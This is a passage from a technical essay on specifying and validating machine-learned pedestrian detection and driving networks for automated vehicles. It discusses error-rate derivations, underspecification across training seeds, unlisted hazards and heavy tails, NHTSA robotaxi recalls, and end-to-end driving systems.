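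The hardest step is to turn a limit on long runs of errors into a limit for one frame. Shahbeigi and colleagues allow a probability of 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ for a run of 143 failures. If each frame failed independently with probability p, the condition would be p¹⁴³ ≤ 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, and p could be as high as 0.86. A detector that was wrong in six frames out of seven would pass. Real errors persist, because consecutive frames look alike, so the calculation includes a growth factor of 1.05. Their result, p < 0.027, follows if each failure in the run is 1.05 times as likely as the one before:

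p¹⁴³ · 1.05^(0+1+…+142) ≤ 6 × 10⁻¹⁰

With p = 0.027, the calculated probability of a failure exceeds 1 about halfway through the run, so the formula is at best a deliberately strict margin and cannot be a realistic model of errors. For a second limit, on 94 consecutive frames without a detection, the study's figure of 0.798 matches the simple formula for independent frames, so the study uses different assumptions for the two limits. Changing the assumption about how errors persist changes the 143-frame limit from 86% to 2.7%.

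A failure probability of 0.027 requires an accuracy of 0.973, but Shahbeigi and colleagues require only 0.889, which allows about four times as many errors. They justify the lower figure by citing other safeguards in the vehicle and validation results, but give no calculation. They also limit the mean squared position error to 0.66 m, although a squared error has to be in square metres. If the limit is meant to be 0.66 m², it allows a typical error of 0.81 m, more than the perception requirement permits.

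Shahbeigi and colleagues' treatment of robustness is easier to reuse. AMLAS has separate requirements for performance and robustness. Shahbeigi and colleagues divide the ODD into partial domains, such as a highway in sunshine and the same highway in rain, and attach performance requirements to each. Together, the partial domains must cover everything in the ODD that could affect the model. Engineers may leave out a condition they consider irrelevant, such as air temperature, but must record the omission. This approach would give SMIRK's phrase "whatever their appearance" a definite meaning, because each type of clothing could have its own limit on missed detections.

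Neither example includes a complete calculation from an acceptable crash rate to a tested component. Borg and colleagues wrote data requirements, produced the data and tested a model, but did not connect their thresholds to a failure rate per hour. Shahbeigi and colleagues started from such a rate, but left the data requirements to future work and did not test a model.

### What practitioners report

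In industry, requirements are often less complete than in these two projects. Khan Mohammad Habibullah and colleagues interviewed 19 people at five companies for a study of automotive perception published in 2024. The interviewees struggled to specify requirements in advance and often relied on scenarios and ODDs instead. They also had trouble breaking requirements down and specifying data and annotations.

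In *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development*, Saeeda and Abraham (2026) examined what happens to requirements as a system changes. They use "requirements debt" to mean requirements that are missing, unclear or out of date and that someone will have to fix later at greater cost. Between March and June 2025, they interviewed 13 practitioners and three researchers for about an hour each. The practitioners worked for vehicle manufacturers, suppliers and annotation companies, mostly in the Swedish car industry. Saeeda and Abraham sorted more than 800 passages from the transcripts into five themes.

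They found that several kinds of requirement tend to fall behind:

- accuracy thresholds, prediction horizons and acceptable uncertainty, when developers retrain or replace a model;
- requirements that come with a new ability, such as how far ahead and how confidently a system must predict a pedestrian's path;
- calibration and interfaces, when a new sensor has a different range or resolution;
- regional differences, for example where countries adapt the crash-avoidance tests of Euro NCAP, the European safety rating programme;
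- limits on reaction time, when the computing hardware or the communication links change.

Saeeda and Abraham say this is mainly because teams can retrain a model faster than others can update the documents, repeat the tests and revise the risk analysis. Responsibility is also spread over several teams and companies, so it may be unclear who has to write a requirement down.

Two interviewees described different ways of setting a target. A solution architect said that his company calculates accuracy for each scenario and takes the worst. A machine-learning engineer said the main requirement was that any regression be "justified by an improvement somewhere else". Under the engineer's rule, a new version could miss more construction workers if it found more children. The architect's rule would prevent that if construction workers were one of the scenarios.

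The study is better evidence that these problems exist than of how common they are, because it does not report how many interviewees described each one. Many of the quotations show only that requirements change, and the link to missing documents comes from the researchers' analysis. The text mentions 13 companies, but the list of interviewees names 11. Saeeda and Abraham recommend that companies keep a register of overdue validations and compliance gaps, and update the safety case each time they retrain the model.

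## Can a component meet every partial specification and still be unsafe?

A component can meet every partial specification and still be unsafe if none of them is a sufficient condition. A pedestrian classifier that outputs "no" for every image satisfies every invariance. It also satisfies every necessary condition, because these restrict only "yes" outputs. Only a sufficient condition rules it out, by requiring a "yes" for a standing body with all its parts.

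Now suppose the classifier answers "yes" only where the sufficient condition holds:

F(I) = yes ⇔ I ⊨ C_suf

The classifier satisfies the sufficient condition by definition. If the two conditions do not contradict each other, every image that meets C_suf also meets C_nec, so the classifier satisfies the necessary condition too. It satisfies an invariance g as long as g never changes whether an image meets C_suf. For example, darkening a photograph slightly leaves the arms and legs visible. The classifier therefore meets all three kinds of constraint, but it misses every wheelchair user and everyone who is sitting or bending down.

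Some invariances cover changes that affect whether an image meets C_suf. If artificial snow covers one arm of a standing person, the altered image no longer meets the condition, but the classifier must still answer "yes". The classifier must therefore accept every image that the permitted changes can produce from an image of a standing person. The specifications still do not cover wheelchair users, because snow, darkness and shifts that leave a person visible cannot turn an image of a standing person into one of a wheelchair user. Engineers can add a sufficient condition for wheelchair users, but the same argument then applies to anyone who meets none of the conditions, such as a person lying in the road.

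At the opposite extreme, a classifier that answers "yes" to everything under 8 feet tall can satisfy the same constraints, but it would make the car brake for every litter bin. If the invariances divide the undecided images into 20 groups and require a single answer for each group, then 2²⁰ classifiers, or about a million, satisfy the specification.

Only data can distinguish between classifiers that meet the same partial specifications, and a labelled image gives the correct answer only for that image and the altered versions that an invariance links to it. Separate test images would expose a classifier that misses everyone who is not standing, but they may not expose a narrower gap. If 0.5% of pedestrians use a wheelchair, a classifier that misses all of them and nobody else has a miss rate of 0.5%, which is within a limit of 1%. A separate limit for wheelchair users would reveal the problem,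 but someone would first have to list wheelchairs as a factor.

The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes the assumption needed to generalize between samples, that an input between two training examples should produce an output between theirs. This is reasonable for a pedestrian at 12 m if the data include similar people at 10 m and 15 m, but it does not cover a wheelchair user if everyone in the data is on foot.

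### Equal scores, different networks

Training selects one of the many functions that the rules and the data permit, partly at random. A number called the random seed determines the network's starting parameters and the order of the training images. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified if it can return many models that score equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. The danger is that these models may behave differently on other data. Earlier researchers had described sets of equally good models, but D'Amour and colleagues showed the practical consequences across several fields.

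In one experiment, researchers trained the image classifier ResNet-50 on the same photographs 50 times, changing only the random seed. They then tested all 50 networks on ordinary photographs, on heavily altered copies, and on ObjectNet, a collection of photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings.

| Test images | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation between networks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
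| Brightness altered | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| Contrast altered | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 points |

The networks scored almost the same on ordinary photographs, but the spread of their scores was more than 20 times as large on pixelated ones. A network's score on ordinary photographs gave little indication of its score on the altered images. The small spread on ObjectNet is misleading because it describes only average scores. On average, two networks gave different answers for 51% of the ObjectNet images, compared with 25% of ordinary photographs of the same kinds of object.

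Another of their experiments tested ten versions of a network for detecting eye disease in retinal photographs. The versions differed more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test set. This result is relevant to a car maker that changes its camera supplier.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from faults that the training data cause. In a well-known medical example, doctors had drawn ink marks around suspicious skin lesions, and a network learned to rely on the ink. Any network trained on such photographs is liable to make that mistake, so the developers need different data. With underspecification, two networks trained in the same way on the same data may differ, one safe and the other unsafe, so the developers have to test each of them under difficult conditions. Retraining can also change how a network behaves, so earlier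 test results do not automatically apply to the retrained version. Salay and colleagues warned in 2017 that this instability makes it hard to reuse parts of an earlier safety assessment.

Later work has narrowed the claim. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, trained a classifier of small photographs 60,000 times with different random seeds. Among the networks trained longest, the best and worst differed by 1.4 percentage points on the test set. Jordan then divided the test set in half. The quarter of the networks that did best on one half beat the average on the other half by only 0.02 points, so nearly all the difference was luck. Genuine differences appeared when the test data came from a different distribution than the training data. Choosing among several networks by ordinary test score therefore gains almost nothing, but choosing by their scores in fog or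 at night may help.

Jordan's networks also differed in which images they got wrong. For example, 36.2% of them classified one test image correctly. Two detectors with the same miss rate may miss different people, and a safety case that reports only the rate does not show which people each detector misses.

Even the order of the training images can affect how well a network handles unfamiliar inputs. In *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023), networks had to judge whether two shapes were the same. Five training runs started from identical parameters and differed only in the order of the examples. For one type of network, one of the five runs did much worse than the others on all three sets of unfamiliar shapes, and for another type, two runs did. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) includes the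 variation between seeds in statistical comparisons of medical-imaging models, so more evidence is needed to claim that one model is better. The same caution applies when a developer replaces a pedestrian detector.

Developers can also use the differences between networks by running several on the same scene. In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026), an ensemble of models disagreed strongly when several extreme conditions coincided and a tree blocked the view. The paper proposes using such results to find the limits of the ODD. As with other redundant models, agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement.

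### Factors that nobody listed

A known unknown is a factor that engineers have identified but whose effect they have not established, such as fog for a new camera. An unknown unknown is a factor that nobody has thought of. A coverage table lists only factors that engineers have identified, so it can reveal missing data for known unknowns but not for unknown unknowns.

The weather row in the example table for a pedestrian detector had no value for smoke. In July 2026 the robotaxi company Zoox filed a recall because its software might not detect and respond to heavy smoke, particularly at active emergency scenes (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044*, 2026). Engineers can easily add smoke near a fire engine to a list once they have thought of it. Catalogues of general weaknesses, such as *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023), can prompt them to look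 for more factors, but cannot list every object or event on the road.

The National Academies point out that vehicles will encounter new things even inside their ODD, and recommend that each learned component have a detector for novel inputs. Such a detector compares the network's internal description of an input with its descriptions of familiar ones. But a network learns only the features it needs for its task, so if a new kind of object differs from familiar ones in some other feature, the network may describe it as a familiar one. *Fail2Drive* (2026), a simulator benchmark for driving models, reports an error that fits this explanation. One model was more likely to detect an animal as a pedestrian if the animal had clearly visible, humanlike legs, and it drew the box around the legs.

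Novelty detectors are also hard to test. Engineers can hold back some unusual inputs during training and then count how many the detector flags. But they must assume that those inputs resemble the unfamiliar inputs the detector will receive after deployment, and the National Academies conclude that nobody can check this assumption beforehand.

Developers can reply that they can cover a factor without naming it. A large random sample of real driving contains unlisted factors at their natural frequency, so the measured error rate already includes their effect. Whenever a new factor turns up, the developers add it to the data and retrain, which reduces the total probability of the factors still unknown. Once that probability is well below the permitted risk, the remaining factors no longer matter.

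**The heavy-tail objection.** Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University objects that rare surprises may never run out. Each may be extremely unlikely, but there may be so many kinds that together they remain common. Suppose a vehicle meets something new once in 1,000 encounters, and its developers perfectly fix every kind of surprise after it first occurs. If kind i has probability pᵢ, the expected probability of meeting a kind that is still unseen after n encounters is

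U(n) = Σ pᵢ · (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ

The result depends on how many kinds there are.

| | Few kinds | Many kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Number of kinds | 100 | 1,000,000 |
| Frequency of each kind | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in a billion |
| Surprises at the start | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Surprises after a million encounters | 1 in 22 million | 1 in 1,001 |

If there are few kinds of problem, a million encounters reveal practically all of them, but if there are many, the developers fix about a thousand and the vehicle is hardly any safer.

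Defenders of the coverage argument can at least measure which case applies. A standard statistical estimate of U(n) is the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by n. In the example with many kinds, nearly all of the thousand surprises occurred once, so the estimate is about 1 in 1,000. If almost every kind had occurred several times, the estimate would be close to zero. But the method requires people to notice every surprise, including harmless ones, and to decide consistently which are the same kind. It also assumes that the roads stay the same, although new vehicles and kinds of clothing keep appearing. Even a low estimate would be hard to confirm at the level collision avoidance requires, for the same reason that testers cannot confirm a rate of 10⁻⁹.

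Nobody has established how rare cases are distributed in pedestrian detection. *Autonomous Driving Research Requires a Community-Driven Data Paradigm* (2026) reports that leading models still fail systematically on rarely used driving data sets, which contain objects, road users and road conditions that standard benchmarks underrepresent. The usual data therefore leave gaps, but these other data sets already contain some of what is missing.

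A recall by the robotaxi company Waymo shows how a known hazard can recur in a different form. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers 3,871 vehicles that might enter freeway construction zones at speed. In April 2026, Waymo cars in Phoenix failed six times to recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved its cars' response to closures. On 18 May, seven of its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. The report says the cars failed to recognise the zone, gave other hazards too much priority, or both.

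Construction zones are a known driving condition, but the particular arrangement of cones and hazards may have been an unknown unknown. Seven cars made the mistake on one day, and errors by cars that share software are not independent. A general obstacle detector might not have helped, since the lane behind a row of cones may be empty.

A car can handle many other surprises cautiously without recognizing them. The National Academies recommend slowing down for an object that the system cannot identify 100 m ahead, and leaving a very large margin around a novel object that looks capable of moving. A car that does this does not need to have seen every costume or vehicle in advance, but it must still detect that something is there and make progress in streets full of slightly unusual objects.

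### From correct frames to a dangerous drive

A perception component can also meet every requirement in every frame and still give the planner misleading information. Czarnecki's sample requirement allowed a position error of ±0.5 m. Suppose a pedestrian is walking towards the lane at 1.5 m/s.

| Time | True distance from the lane | Reported distance | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 3.00 m | 2.50 m | −0.50 m |
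| 0.5 s | 2.25 m | 2.75 m | +0.50 m |

Both reports are within the limit, but together they make the pedestrian appear to be walking away from the lane at 0.5 m/s. Using more frames would help if the errors varied randomly, but not if they drifted slowly in one direction. A requirement on position therefore also needs a requirement on velocity, or a limit on how fast the error may change.

Other dangerous combinations involve different components. Waymo's cars have features that keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025, Waymo released software with a new method for predicting what other road users intend to do. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the updated software sometimes treated a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing. The sensors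 were working, and no collision resulted, but Waymo knew of 12 citations. The new predictions may have been more accurate on average. The danger arose from how an older feature used them, so a test of the predictor alone could easily have missed it.

In *What's Really Different with AI?*, Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025) therefore place the specification at the level of the vehicle's behaviour. Engineers start from laws, standards and public expectations, describe the scenarios in the ODD, and state how the vehicle should behave in each. They can analyse hazards at this level before anyone decides which parts will use machine learning. They then work out what the vehicle must be able to do and what each component must contribute.

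In a hypothetical example from Nolte and colleagues, a car passes a row of parked vehicles, and a pedestrian is about to step out from between two of them. The hazardous behaviour is following the lane too fast to stop. A detector that reports every visible pedestrian has made no error, because this one is hidden until the last moment. The specification lacks a requirement to represent hidden areas that could contain people. Nolte and colleagues conclude that the vehicle must also be able to respond to hidden road users, and that the training data must also contain labelled hidden areas. If someone could step out 10 m ahead, the braking values used earlier for a dry road limit the car to about 29 km/h.

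Part of this requirement is easier to specify than "pedestrian" because software can calculate from lidar and a map which parts of the road are out of view, without a definition of a person. But engineers still need to set component targets. ISO/PAS 8800 starts from system-level requirements that engineers have already written, and Nolte and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a complete method for turning those into performance limits for a learned component. They call their approach a starting point, and the example contains no measurements.

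Nolte and colleagues also dispute the idea that machine learning is mainly to blame. Koopman has said that machine learning "breaks the Vee" (the V model). They reply that the open world breaks it too, because engineers cannot foresee every situation for a conventionally programmed vehicle either. The parked-car example supports them, because a programmed system with the same incomplete specification would also drive too fast. Their reply does not apply to underspecification, which comes from learning.

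### When one network drives

The specifications discussed so far apply to a separate perception component. In an end-to-end system, one network is instead trained to turn sensor data into a planned path or into steering and braking commands. Salay and Czarnecki excluded such systems from their 2018 scheme, and in 2017 Salay and colleagues recommended that ISO 26262 not encourage them. The standard relies on a stable architecture of units that people can develop and check separately. Parts of a trained network may seem to have distinct functions, but they can change arbitrarily when the network is retrained on slightly different data. Salay and colleagues also cited work suggesting that an end-to-end network may in some cases need exponentially more training data than a programmed architecture. They added that a modular system has the same problem if one of its learned components is too large.

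Not all companies have followed the recommendation. Tesla's 2024 release notes for FSD version 12 described a single end-to-end network for driving on city streets. Waymo's recall reports of 2025 and 2026 describe functions that its engineers can address separately, such as recognising construction zones, predicting the behaviour of other road users and prioritising hazards. The reports do not establish that each function has its own network.

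Defenders of end-to-end driving have a reasonable case. A hand-designed interface can discard information that the planner needs, as in Tempe, where Uber's software lost the woman's previous positions whenever it reclassified her. A single network has no such interface and can learn which details matter. Developers can also judge it by how it drives, which suits a vehicle-level specification.

Judging a component by how it drives is difficult. Developers often compare a network's outputs with what a human driver did in recorded scenes, because this is cheap and safe. But Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, found that two models with identical prediction errors can differ dramatically in how well they drive. Choosing better validation data and measures improved the correlation between offline results and driving quality. *Scalable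 Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (2025) says it is still unclear whether current offline tests adequately reflect driving on the road.

Underspecification affects these networks too. *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (2019) trained the same driving network 12 times with different random seeds and estimated that its success rate in dense traffic could vary by up to 42%. Pretraining the network on ordinary photographs reduced this variation from 23% to 4% on empty roads, but only from 42% to 38% in dense traffic.

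Developers can train a driving network to produce auxiliary outputs that describe the scene, as well as a planned path. *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets* (2024) describes one such network, TF++, which outputs boxes around objects, the distance of each pixel and a labelled map of the surroundings. Training it on these tasks before it learned to drive raised its driving score slightly, from 85 to 87. Engineers can apply height limits, temporal rules and coverage tests to the boxes, but the planned path need not depend on the boxes. In *Fail2Drive*, TF++ sometimes avoided an obstacle even though it had perceived the obstacle's orientation incorrectly. A network could also output a correct box around a pedestrian and still plan a path through it.

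A safety envelope, such as the lidar check described earlier, can stop the car whatever trajectory the network plans. Engineers can also require that darkening the image slightly moves the trajectory by no more than, say, 20 cm. They need to choose such rules carefully. For example, mirroring the image should not simply mirror the steering, because traffic in the mirrored image drives on the wrong side of the road.

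The proof about the classifier has a parallel in driving. A car that never moves satisfies any rule against driving into people, so developers also need to require progress. Tests similarly need to balance changes that require a response with changes that don't. The models in *Fail2Drive* did best when the right response to a change was to keep driving normally, and much worse when an unfamiliar obstacle required a new manoeuvre, so a test set made up mostly of harmless changes would overstate their ability.

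Limits on a vehicle's operating domain, meaning where and when it may drive, do not depend on how its software is divided. In April 2026 an empty Waymo car detected flood water on a road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) limit, slowed down and drove on. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the interim remedy for 3,791 vehicles used weather-related controls and map changes to exclude conditions with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads while Waymo worked on a permanent fix. A company could restrict an end-to-end system in the same way without knowing anything about the network's internals, but only for hazards that a forecast or a map can reveal in advance.
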